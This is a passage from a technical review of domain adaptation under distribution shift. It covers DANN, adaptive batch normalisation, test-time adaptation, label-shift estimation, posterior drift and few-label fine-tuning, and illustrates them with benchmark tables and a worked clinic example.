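Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, tested the effect of class proportions more directly. They first ran DANN on four standard image benchmarks with fairly balanced classes, then unbalanced the source by keeping only 30% of the examples from half of the classes. They also tried a version of DANN that weights each source example by the estimated ratio P_T(y)/P_S(y) for its class. The table gives the average target accuracy in per cent.

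| Benchmark | Source classes | No adaptation | DANN | DANN with class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Original | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 |
| Digits | Unbalanced | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 |
| VisDA | Original | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| VisDA | Unbalanced | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 |
| Office-31 | Original | 77.8 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| Office-31 | Unbalanced | 75.7 | 76.2 | 82.6 |
| Office-Home | Original | 56.4 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
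| Office-Home | Unbalanced | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

DANN improved accuracy by 3 to 16 points on the original benchmarks. When the source classes were unbalanced, the gain fell by about half on the digit benchmarks and almost disappeared on Office-31 and Office-Home.

Class weights recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the example where 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are sick, the weights make the source half sick too, so the minimum of 0.4 no longer applies. In a further test on the unbalanced digits, using the true class ratios only in the classifier's objective raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, while using them only in the adversarial objective raised it to 94.4%. This is good evidence that matching features despite different class ratios caused most of the loss.

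The table makes ordinary DANN look better than it is, though. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report the best target accuracy each method reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels. On the unbalanced digits, DANN's accuracy fell after a few epochs, so a user without target labels who trained for longer would probably get a worse model than the table suggests.

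In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test under more realistic conditions. They took 56 source–target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, and varied the target's class proportions at several levels of severity, producing 560 pairs. Examples of the same class also differ between domains, as in tissue images from different hospitals, so most pairs combine label shift with other changes. They compared 13 methods and trained more than 30,000 models, using accuracy on held-out source data to decide when to stop training.

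When class proportions were the same in the source and target or differed slightly, adaptation often improved on a model trained only on the source. Under the most severe change, every popular method except Noisy Student did worse than the source-only model. The failures occurred in adversarial alignment, in self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions on target inputs, and in methods that adjust a trained model to the target.

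Garg and colleagues then added two corrections. During training, they balanced the classes in both domains, using predicted labels for the target. Afterwards, they adjusted the classifier to an estimate of the target's class proportions. Together, these corrections often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the class proportions had changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions had stayed the same. No single method was best everywhere. For text, the best result came from a model trained only on source data with the second correction, so adapting to the target's inputs added no benefit.

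RLSbench reports less favourable results than the 2020 work for the class-weighted version of DANN. This version improved on ordinary DANN, but under severe changes it often did worse than the source-only model. Part of the difference from the 2020 results may come from stronger source-only models, which Garg and colleagues trained with extensive data augmentation. The stopping rule also matters, since stopping on source accuracy rather than target accuracy changed results by about 2 points for images and 8 points for tabular data. The RLSbench figures are more relevant to anyone without target labels.

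### Alignment after training

A simpler kind of alignment adjusts a trained network. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract the mean of each channel (the output of one image filter) and divide by its standard deviation, so that the next layer receives inputs in a consistent range. Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) recomputes these means and standard deviations on target images and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

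Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, measured when this helps and when it does harm. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Original network | With AdaBN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted by noise, blur and so on | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet, corrupted in the same ways | 38.1 | 46.9 |
| ImageNet with altered textures and styles | 7.1 | 10.2 |
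| ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with a black border | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| TinyImageNet with a black border | 22.6 | 11.8 |

Label shift can make adaptation harmful. In one illustration, two equally common classes have inputs centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier separates them at 0. If the negative class grows to 7/8 of the target, the overall mean falls from 0 to −1.5. Without adaptation, the classifier would still be wrong only about 2% of the time. Moving the mean back to 0 shifts the centre of the negative class to −0.5 and raises the error to about 27%. In an experiment on real images, accuracy with AdaBN fell below 50% when the corrupted CIFAR-10 target contained only one of the ten classes.

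AdaBN can also fail when neither the class proportions nor the labelling rule changes. Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the edges of each image, leaving only the central quarter of its area visible. AdaBN calculates one mean per channel across all positions in the image, so the black border changes the mean, and the correction then distorts the centre, where the object is. This nearly halved accuracy on TinyImageNet.

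A simplified version has two pixels. The first is centred on 2 for negatives and 6 for positives, and the classifier uses only this pixel, separating the classes at 4. The second is centred on 4 for both classes and carries no information about the class. The mean over both pixels is 4. If the second pixel becomes 0, the mean falls to 2, and AdaBN moves values of 2 up to 4. The negatives are now centred on the classifier's boundary, so it misclassifies half of them, even though the first pixel's input values have not changed.

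AdaBN can also fail when a shift affects some examples and not others, as with the ordinary CIFAR-10 images in the table. The network was trained on a mixture of cropped and uncropped images, but the test set contains only uncropped ones. This difference doesn't harm the original network, but it changes the averages, and AdaBN's adjustment for that change lowers accuracy by 2 points. When Burns and Steinhardt cropped the target images the same way as in training before recomputing the averages, accuracy returned to 94.8%.

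They point out that covariate shift holds exactly in the two-pixel example and should hold at least approximately for the real images, because a border or a crop rarely changes what a picture shows. AdaBN depends on the stronger assumption that the shift rescales a channel in the same way for every image and at every position. Corruptions such as blur come close to meeting this assumption, which helps explain AdaBN's success on those benchmarks.

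### Adapting while the model is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model as unlabelled inputs arrive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes corruptions, sensor changes and variations in style as the most widely studied setting, but adds that real shifts often combine covariate shift with label shift. Some recent tests include both. For example, *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) uses a "mild" setting, in which examples of different classes arrive in random order, and a "wild" one, which includes changing class proportions, single images and mixtures of shifts.

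In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the written names of the classes. They created label shift by reordering the test images so that those of the same class tended to arrive together. Most methods stayed close to the accuracy of unadapted CLIP and did worse as the grouping became stronger. These methods avoided the severe collapse that earlier methods often suffer on such streams. Huang and colleagues think this is because CLIP already has broad knowledge of the classes.

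Two methods designed for such streams, StatA and MOON, benefited more as the grouping became stronger. In the most extreme case, where the classes arrived separately, they reached 53.5% and 71.0%. A method that models changes in the class mix can therefore benefit from them.

A second risk comes from updating the model continuously. TPT, one of these methods, normally resets the model after each image. When Huang and colleagues removed the reset, accuracy fell below 10% within four blocks of 500 images and ended at around 3%, because early mistakes reinforced later ones. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) cites the same build-up of errors under long or severe shifts as a reason to request occasional labels during use. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) counts imperfect substitutes for labels among the intrinsic limits of such methods.

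Huang and colleagues do not test concept shift, but a change such as the clinic's wider definition leaves the inputs the same, so these methods would adapt just as they would have without the change. Many methods minimise entropy, which makes the model more certain of its predictions. At the clinic, that would push the estimated chance of disease for a patient with the symptom from 31% towards 0, although the true chance under the new definition is 65%.

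### Why the estimated accuracy can look fine

A user without target labels might hope to detect such failures by estimating the model's accuracy from unlabelled data. One simple estimate is the model's average confidence, the probability it gives to the label it chooses. Huang and colleagues found that average confidence had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy across batches of test images, and that entropy did about as well, with a correlation of −0.93.

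These results come from images whose labels keep their meaning. A blurred picture is harder to recognise and the model is less certain, so confidence and accuracy fall together. The clinic is an example of other shifts. Its model outputs the true source probabilities and predicts "healthy" for everybody, with 69% confidence for patients with the symptom and 97% for the rest.

| Change | Patients with the symptom | Average confidence | Actual accuracy |
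|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 90% | 90% |
| Referral by symptom (covariate shift) | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| Outbreak (label shift) | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| New strain (conditional shift) | 23% | 91% | 90% |
| Wider definition (concept shift) | 26% | 90% | 81% |

Average confidence depends only on the inputs and the model. It is the same for the referral unit and the outbreak, although accuracy differs by 33 points, and the wider definition does not change it. More elaborate estimates from unlabelled data have the same limit, because two targets with identical inputs must get the same estimate. Even where confidence follows accuracy, it can be too high or too low. On ImageNetV2, Burns and Steinhardt measured an average gap of 10.6 points between confidence and accuracy, which AdaBN reduced only to 10.3.

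Alignment can also remove evidence that the target differs from the source. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the target inputs lie far outside the source range, which a simple check would detect. After alignment, the target features are indistinguishable from the source features. A classifier that labels every source example correctly and with full confidence is then equally confident on every target example, so its accuracy on the target would be estimated from that confidence as 100%, when it is actually 0%.

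### When alignment can be expected to work

DANN did better than no adaptation on all four of the original image benchmarks, by as much as 16 points, so the failures are not typical of those data. The classes in these benchmarks are fairly balanced and keep the same meaning in every domain, and the domains differ mainly in style. Burns and Steinhardt likewise found that AdaBN helps most with changes in texture and other local details. If every picture becomes greener, a moderate amount of green is no longer evidence of a frog, and AdaBN corrects for this by subtracting the new mean.

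Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a condition under which aligned features are safe. Each class must have the same distribution of features in source and target, though the class proportions may differ. They call this generalised label shift. When it holds, any classifier that uses the features satisfies

ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 · (the highest error rate for any one class in the source)

If the classifier misclassifies at most 5% of each source class, the two errors sum to at most 10%. Measuring the right-hand side requires only source labels, but checking the condition requires target labels.

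Class weights are enough to reach this condition if the features form separate clusters and each cluster contains a single class, the same one in both domains. Matching the weighted source features to the target features then also matches the features of each class. Zhao and colleagues' counterexample violates the cluster requirement because the features above ½ belong to one class in the source and to the other in the target. Its classes are already balanced, so class weights would change nothing.

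Class-wise alignment is meant to match each class separately. Contrastive adaptation networks, which Liu and colleagues review, alternately estimate the target labels by clustering and bring together features of the same estimated class. This can handle classes that change in different ways if the estimated labels are mostly right. If one hospital calls "healthy" what another calls "sick", the estimates will be wrong, and the method will match each class with its opposite.

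Partial alignment leaves some of the network unadjusted. Burns and Steinhardt reasoned that early layers respond to edges and colours, which most classes share, while later layers respond to features of particular classes. When they applied AdaBN to all but the last 16 of 37 normalisation layers, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images stayed high even when the target data contained only one class. Leaving out the first layers instead did not help. Partial alignment therefore suits a change in image quality combined with a change in class proportions. It is unlikely to solve the black-border problem, because that distortion is already visible after the first normalisation layer.

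## What do methods for label, conditional and concept shift need?

A method that adapts to a changed P(Y|X) must assume that something else stayed the same, because unlabelled target data are compatible with any labelling rule. A few target labels allow weaker assumptions, but a learner rarely has enough labels to ignore the source data.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it uses from the target |
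|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift estimation | P(X\|Y) is fixed | Unlabelled inputs |
| Sparse joint shift | P(X\|Y) is fixed among examples with the same values of a few inputs | Unlabelled inputs |
| Proxies for a hidden group | All relations are fixed within each group | Unlabelled inputs |
| Location-scale restriction | The inputs of each class have only moved or stretched | Unlabelled inputs |
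| Several sources | The target differs from the sources in the ways they differ from each other | Unlabelled inputs |
| Posterior drift | Each input has the same most probable label in both domains | Some labels |
| Fine-tuning | What the model learned from the source is still a good starting point | Some labels |

### Label shift: finding the new class proportions

Under label shift, the learner only needs to find how common each class has become. At the clinic from the first section, this took one equation, because the input was a single symptom. With X-rays, nobody can estimate how often each possible image occurs among the sick and the healthy. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) avoids this problem by using a classifier's prediction in place of the image.

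If P(X|Y) is fixed, the classifier flags the same share of sick patients in the target as in the source, and the same share of healthy ones. Suppose it flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in held-out source data, and 50% of all target patients. These are the same figures as for the symptom in the outbreak, so solving the same equation gives 50% for π, the share of target patients who are sick. The learner then retrains with the outbreak's class weights, 5 for each sick source example and about 0.56 for each healthy one.

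With k classes, there are k equations:

μ_i = Σ_j C_ij w_j

Here μ_i is the share of target examples that the classifier puts in class i, C_ij is the share of source examples that it puts in class i and that belong to class j, and w_j is the weight P_T(j)/P_S(j). The learner can measure μ and C and then solve for w.

The share of patients a classifier flags is not itself a good estimate of the share who have the disease. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a pneumonia classifier flags 0.1% of patients in summer and 5% in January. If it flags half of the pneumonia cases and almost nobody else, about 10% of the January patients have pneumonia.

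The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix C has an inverse. At the clinic, the most accurate classifier predicts "healthy" for everybody, and the method cannot use it because it flags nobody in either group. A classifier that flags everyone with the symptom makes twice as many mistakes in the source (20% instead of 10%), but the method can use it. The estimate is more precise when the classifier separates the classes better. If it flags 80% of one group and 20% of the other, an error of one percentage point in the share of target patients flagged changes π by 1.7 points. If it flags 55% and 45%, the same error changes π by 10 points. Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound on the error in w that depends on the classifier, the number of classes and the sample sizes, but not on the number of input variables.

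The learner can use source data to check that C has an inverse and that every class is present, but not that P(X|Y) is the same in the target. The table shows the estimates for all four changes at the clinic, made with the classifier that flags everyone with the symptom.

| Change | Patients flagged | Estimated share sick | True share sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak (label shift) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
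| Referral by symptom (covariate shift) | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| New strain (conditional shift) | 23% | 5% | 10% |
| Wider definition (concept shift) | 26% | 10% | 19% |

Only the estimate for the outbreak is right, though all four look plausible. Lipton and colleagues also propose a test for label shift, which compares the distribution of predictions in source and target. This test too assumes that P(X|Y) is fixed, so it would detect no change after doctors widened the definition.

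### When a few inputs shift with the label

A second symptom can show that the estimate at the referral unit is wrong. Suppose the clinic also records fever, which affects 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, whether or not they have the first symptom. In the outbreak, 35% of patients have a fever, which gives (35 − 10)/50 = 50% sick, the same as the estimate from the first symptom. At the referral unit, about 18% have a fever, which gives 17% sick, while the first symptom gives 50%. The two estimates would agree under label shift, so the clinic can reject label shift there without diagnosing anyone.

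The estimate from fever is correct because the unit selected patients only by the other symptom. Chen and colleagues build on this idea with sparse joint shift. They allow any change in the joint distribution of the label and a small set of inputs, and assume that the distribution of the remaining inputs, given that set and the label, stays fixed. This is label shift within each group of examples with the same values of the shifted inputs.

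At the clinic, we can apply the method for label shift to the patients who have the first symptom. If a share s of them are sick, 0.6s + 0.1(1 − s) of them have a fever. The fever rate is 25% at the referral unit and 50% in the outbreak, which gives s = 31% and s = 80%. Both estimates are correct, and getting them did not require knowing which type of shift had occurred. The method also handles the new strain, where a fever rate of 21% gives s = 22%. It fails for the wider definition because the inputs have not changed, so the estimate stays at 31% when the true share is 65%. The reclassified patients have fevers as rarely as the healthy do, which breaks the assumption that 60% of the sick have a fever.

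This calculation relies on knowing that only the first symptom may have shifted. If the clinic didn't know which symptom may have shifted, it would need at least three symptoms, because the others must still distinguish the sick from the healthy whichever one it suspects. Chen and colleagues show that the necessary condition can fail when more than half of the inputs may shift. Their method for discrete data tries each candidate set of inputs, finds the weights that make the source most closely resemble the target, and keeps the set with the best match.

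They tested it on COVID-19 test records by simulating a variant that is more harmful to older people. In the source data, 40% of tests were positive in both age groups. In the target data, 80% were positive among the old and 50% among the young. The classifier's accuracy fell by 15.5 points. The method identified age as the shifted input and estimated a fall of 16.7 points, compared with 26.3 for black-box shift estimation and 1.6 for the covariate shift method KLIEP.

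The next table covers real shifts between American states or between years. It shows the root-mean-square error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Domains | Sparse joint shift, continuous version | Sparse joint shift, discrete version | Black-box shift estimation | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | States | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | States | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
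| Insurance | Years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The improvement is clear for the comparisons between states. For insurance, the discrete version did slightly worse than black-box shift estimation, although Chen and colleagues write that their approach consistently did better. KLIEP did worst on insurance, yet WhyShift found that covariate shift caused most of the drops in a similar comparison between years. KLIEP's errors may therefore come from difficulty estimating the density ratio rather than from wrongly assuming covariate shift.

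These experiments measure how well the method predicts a model's accuracy, not whether it can improve the model. The estimated weights depend on both x and y, so a learner could also train with them, but they would need to be accurate for individual examples and not just on average. A poor match between the reweighted source and the target is evidence against sparse joint shift, but a good match does not confirm it, as the wider definition shows.

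### When the shifted variable is hidden

Methods for sparse joint shift need target records that contain the inputs that shift with the label. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* addresses a change in the proportions of groups that the target records do not identify.

As in the earlier vaccination example, suppose that among patients with a symptom, 10% of the vaccinated and 60% of the unvaccinated have the disease. Nobody without the symptom has the disease. The symptom affects 10% of the vaccinated and 40% of the unvaccinated, and half of the source patients are vaccinated. Therefore, 25% of source patients have the symptom, and half of those have the disease.

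In the target, only 16% have the symptom, and nobody knows who is vaccinated. If v is the vaccinated share, then 0.1v + 0.4(1 − v) = 0.16, so v is 80%. This is the same calculation as for label shift, with the hidden group in place of the label. The learner then reweights the groups:

P_T(y|x) ∝ Σ_u P_S(y|x,u) P_S(u|x) · P_T(u)/P_S(u)

where u is the group. Among target patients with the symptom, half are now vaccinated, so the chance of disease is 0.5 · 10% + 0.5 · 60% = 35%. A learner that assumed covariate shift would keep the source's 50%, and one that assumed label shift would arrive at 12.5%.

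This version needs vaccination records in the source. Without them, the method can still work if the source has two other variables. One is a proxy, a noisy indicator of the group that has no other connection with the patient's data. The paper suggests the region where a patient lives as a proxy for income. The other is a "concept", a summary that accounts for the whole relation between inputs and label within each group, such as a physician's notes on whether and how far an infection has spread. The inputs and the proxy must each have at least as many possible values as there are groups, and the relation between concept and label must differ between groups.

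Under these conditions, the source data determine the groups, though not their names. The names do not matter because the formula sums over all the groups. The learner can then adapt to any number of targets without retraining, using only their unlabelled inputs. The hardest condition to check is that the proxy is connected with the data only through the groups. If people in one region also see a doctor earlier, their symptoms will differ for a reason unrelated to income. Researchers cannot test for such a connection directly because they have not observed the groups.

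### Conditional shift: limiting how each class can change

Unrestricted conditional shift leaves too many unknowns, as the example of the clinic's new strain showed. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang et al., 2013) makes the problem solvable by restricting how the inputs can change. Each class's inputs may move and stretch by different amounts from those of other classes, but the shape of their distribution stays the same. When the input is a single measurement, a value x in class y becomes s_y · x + b_y, so the learner has two unknowns per class.

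Suppose that 10% of source patients are sick, and that readings on a blood test are spread evenly from 0 to 4 for healthy patients and from 6 to 8 for sick ones. In the target, 90% of readings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 and 10% from 8 to 12. If 10% of patients are still sick, the smaller group must be the sick patients, so the learner can diagnose every target patient without any target labels. Healthy patients' readings have risen by 1, while sick patients' readings have moved up and doubled in spread.

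Under generalised target shift, P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change, and this example no longer has a unique solution. Sick patients could now make up 90% of the total, with readings from 1 to 5, while the readings of the healthy 10% have moved up to between 8 and 12. Both explanations fit the data because both classes have the same flat shape, so moving and stretching can turn either into the other. If healthy readings formed a symmetrical bell curve and sick readings had a long tail, we could tell the classes apart by their shapes.

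The restriction suits instruments that change their scale or zero point. It doesn't help with the clinic's yes-or-no symptom, because a variable with two values has no shape to preserve. If no combination of moved and stretched classes can reproduce the target distribution, the assumption is wrong, but a combination that fits well could still have the wrong labels. For images, researchers, including Tachet des Combes and colleagues in the experiments described earlier, have combined learned features with class weights instead of using an explicit formula for how each class moves.

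### Learning from several sources how the data change

The methods so far require a researcher to choose in advance what stays fixed. With several labelled sources, the learner can look for what stays fixed in the data. Suppose that ten clinics differ in how common the disease is, but at every clinic the symptom affects about 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. If half of the patients at an eleventh clinic have the symptom, the likely explanation is an outbreak. If the ten clinics instead differ in how common the symptom is, but 31% of patients with the symptom are sick at every clinic, the eleventh clinic is more likely to be a referral unit.

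Zhang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. They draw a graph of the dependencies between the variables. For each relation that changes across domains, they add a parameter that takes its own value in each domain. The learner finds from the source domains which parameters vary and over what range. In the target domain, it infers their values from the unlabelled inputs and averages its predictions over the values that remain plausible. It has to adapt only the distributions of the label and of the variables that depend directly on it.

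Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, extend the approach to images, whose relevant variables are hidden in the pixels. They divide the hidden variables that matter for prediction into causes of the label, effects of the label, and other causes of those effects. In their example, the label is whether a picture shows a horse. A horse's head is among the features that define the label, a saddle is an effect of it, and part of the background may be another cause of that effect. A change in the causes corresponds to covariate shift, a change in the label's own distribution to label shift, and a change in its effects to conditional shift. The prediction combines two pieces:

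P_T(y|x) ∝ P_T(effects | y, other causes) · P_T(y | causes)

Both pieces may differ between domains. Ng and colleagues prove that unlabelled target data is enough to identify them if only a limited number of parameters change and the sources vary enough. With n hidden variables, the proof requires more than 2n domains, plus one for each link between the variables. Four hidden variables would need at least nine domains, but the experiments used benchmarks with three sources and one target. On Office-Home, the method's average accuracy was about one point above that of the strongest competitor. This shows that the method is competitive, but it does not test the theorem, because the benchmark almost certainly does not meet the theorem's conditions. Office-Home also uses the same class names in every domain, so it contains no change of definition.

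With several sources, the learner can also partly check a method by treating each source in turn as the target, hiding its labels, adapting, and comparing the predictions with the true labels. Good results would show that the method handles the differences among the sources, but not that the real target differs in the same way. A hospital that has adopted a definition used by none of the sources would still get wrong predictions.

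Data from earlier periods can also serve as sources. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) adapted a neural network that takes a table of labelled examples as context and predicts new labels without further training. They pretrained it on about 31 million synthetic datasets, each generated by a causal model whose relations change over time. The user supplies dated, labelled examples from a real dataset, and the network extrapolates the change to later dates.

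On later periods of ten real datasets, the network's accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 71.2% for the strongest alternative. Its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, was only slightly higher, at 0.822 compared with 0.820. The gains were much larger on eight synthetic datasets, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.4% and AUC from 0.749 to 0.844. Helli and colleagues attribute the difference partly to stronger shifts in the synthetic data and partly to the complexity of real shifts. A user can hold out the latest labelled period to check whether past trends would have predicted it. If the share of patients with a symptom who are sick has risen steadily from 31% to 41%, the network may predict the next step, but it cannot predict that a new definition of the illness will take effect next month.

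### Causal representations can bring the old assumption back

Another approach uses causal knowledge to choose inputs. Javidian (2026), in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, compresses only inputs from the label's Markov blanket into a short summary for predicting the label. The blanket consists of the label's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, the same three kinds of variable that Ng and colleagues separate. Once their values are known, the remaining variables add nothing to the prediction. The method requires knowledge of the blanket and assumes that P(label | blanket) is the same in source and target. It uses no target labels.

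In a synthetic test, a few stable causes determine the label and also drive a large block of other variables. In the target, the relation between the causes and those other variables changes sign. The summary from the blanket predicts the target's labels with an R² of 0.82, while a summary from all the inputs has an R² of −15.89, far worse than predicting the average label every time.

However, the labelling rule does not change in this test. Once the stable causes are known, the other variables add no information about the label in either domain, so P(Y|X) is the same in both domains when X includes all the inputs. With enough data, an ordinary regression on all the inputs would also give the unstable variables no weight. The test therefore shows that choosing inputs carefully can protect a compressed model under covariate shift.

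The method's central assumption is that covariate shift holds for a chosen set of inputs. Javidian presents the method as suitable for label shift too, but the clinic's outbreak is a counterexample. The symptom belongs to the disease's blanket because it is an effect of the disease, yet the chance of disease given the symptom rose from 31% to 80%. Source data can help find the blanket, but only target labels or outside knowledge can show whether its relation to the label has stayed the same.

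### Concept shift: what target labels are worth

In *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, Cai and Wei (2019) work out how much source labels still help when the target domain has labels too. They study "posterior drift", where P(Y|X) changes while the inputs have almost the same distribution. One of their examples is crowdsourcing, with many unreliable labels from the public and a few better ones from experts.

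Let η_S(x) and η_T(x) be the probabilities that x has the label 1 in source and target. Cai and Wei assume that both lie on the same side of ½, and that

|η_S(x) − ½| ≥ C · |η_T(x) − ½|^γ

for some constant C. The exponent γ measures how weak the source's signal may be. Suppose C is 1 and an input has the label 1 with probability 60% in the target. If γ is 1, the probability in the source is at least 60%. If γ is 2, it may be as low as 51%, which makes the source label little better than a coin toss.

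Cai and Wei prove that the best achievable excess error, meaning the error above that of the best possible classifier, shrinks as a power of

n_S^((2β + d)/(2γβ + d)) + n_T

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target labels, d is the number of inputs, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly η_T changes. The first term converts source labels into an equivalent number of target labels. With two inputs and β = 1, ignoring constants, 10,000 source labels are worth 10,000 target labels if γ is 1, about 460 if γ is 2, and 100 if γ is 3. If γ is ½, they are worth about 215,000, because the source labels are then more reliable than the target's.

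The learner does not need to know γ. Cai and Wei's adaptive classifier labels each new input by a vote among its nearest neighbours from both domains, starting with a few and adding more until one label is clearly ahead. Its convergence rate is worse than if γ were known by only a logarithmic factor in the amount of data. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, extend the result to cases where the source probabilities are smooth too, and find that the achievable rate depends on the relative smoothness of the source and target probabilities.

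The theory covers only changes that leave the best prediction for each input the same. The clinic's new strain qualifies, because a patient with the symptom is still more likely to be healthy than sick. The wider definition does not, because it raises that patient's chance of being sick from 31% to 65%, which makes "sick" the best prediction. More source labels would then increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer. The clinic can use target labels to test the assumption, at least for common inputs. If 13 of 20 diagnosed patients with the symptom were sick, the clinic would have good reason to doubt that "healthy" was still the best prediction.

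### Adapting with 32 labels

Fine-tuning makes no formal assumption about how the rule has changed. The learner trains on the source, then continues training on a few labelled target examples. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested this on the census questions that WhyShift also uses, with 2,550 pairs of states for each of three questions. They wrote each person's record as text, giving the name and value of each variable, and used a language model to turn the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network on 20,000 people from the source state to predict the answer from the embedding, then fine-tuned it on 32 labelled people from the target state and used another 32 to choose its settings.

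On public health insurance, fine-tuning raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by an average of 1.2 points across all pairs. The gain rose to 5.4 points among the 500 pairs with the largest changes in P(Y|X), where the fine-tuned model scored 2.2 points higher than XGBoost. Before fine-tuning, a network using the embeddings scored higher than the same kind of network using ordinary table columns by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for moving house, but it scored lower for insurance.

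In the comparisons behind these gains, the fine-tuned networks used 64 target labels, 32 for fine-tuning and 32 for choosing settings, while the other networks used only 32, all for choosing settings. Zeng and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison in which both versions had 64. On the insurance and moving-house tasks, using half the labels for fine-tuning was clearly better than using all of them to choose settings, but on the income task it was only marginally better. Updating the whole network usually gave similar results to updating only a small part of it.

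In practice, fine-tuning requires more than 64 labels. The 32 people used to choose settings were balanced between positive and negative answers, and if one person in five is positive, finding 16 positives takes about 80 random labels. A practitioner with a single target also can't easily confirm a gain of 5 points, because an accuracy of 75% measured on 32 people has a standard error of about 8 points. Zeng and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. The evidence supports fine-tuning as a reasonable default for these questions, but it doesn't show that 32 labels are enough for any particular target.

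### Choosing which labels and variables to collect

When labels are scarce, it helps to collect them where the rule has changed. After the clinic widens its definition, a random sample of 32 patients will include only about eight with the symptom, so the estimated chance of disease among patients with the symptom will have a standard error of about 17 points. If the clinic instead selects 32 patients who all have the symptom, the standard error is about 8 points. It must then correct for selecting patients by symptom when it calculates the overall share of sick patients.

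Nobody knows in advance where the rule has changed. A small random sample can suggest where to look, and so can someone who knows why the change happened, such as the doctors who rewrote the definition. Liu, Wang and colleagues used plentiful labels to find the people in Puerto Rico for whom the source and target models disagreed most. With only a few labels, the target model would be unreliable, so some labels should still go to patients outside the suspected group.

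That comparison led to a missing variable, English proficiency, and adding it removed most of the drop in accuracy. Adding a variable replaces the assumption that P(Y|X) is the same in both domains with the weaker assumption that it is the same once X includes the new variable. The variable must be recorded in both domains, and it must vary within the source, or the model cannot learn how Y depends on it.

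Zeng and colleagues tried to add background knowledge by giving the network an embedding of the Wikipedia text about each state's economy. Without fine-tuning, the text raised the score for income but lowered it for moving house. Each network trained on a single state, where everyone had the same text, so the source data had no variation to show how a different economy would affect the answer. With fine-tuning on 32 target labels, the text added an average of 1.4 points for insurance but still lowered the score for moving house. Training on several states would expose the network to different economies, although 50 states are a small sample for learning how a long text relates to people's answers.
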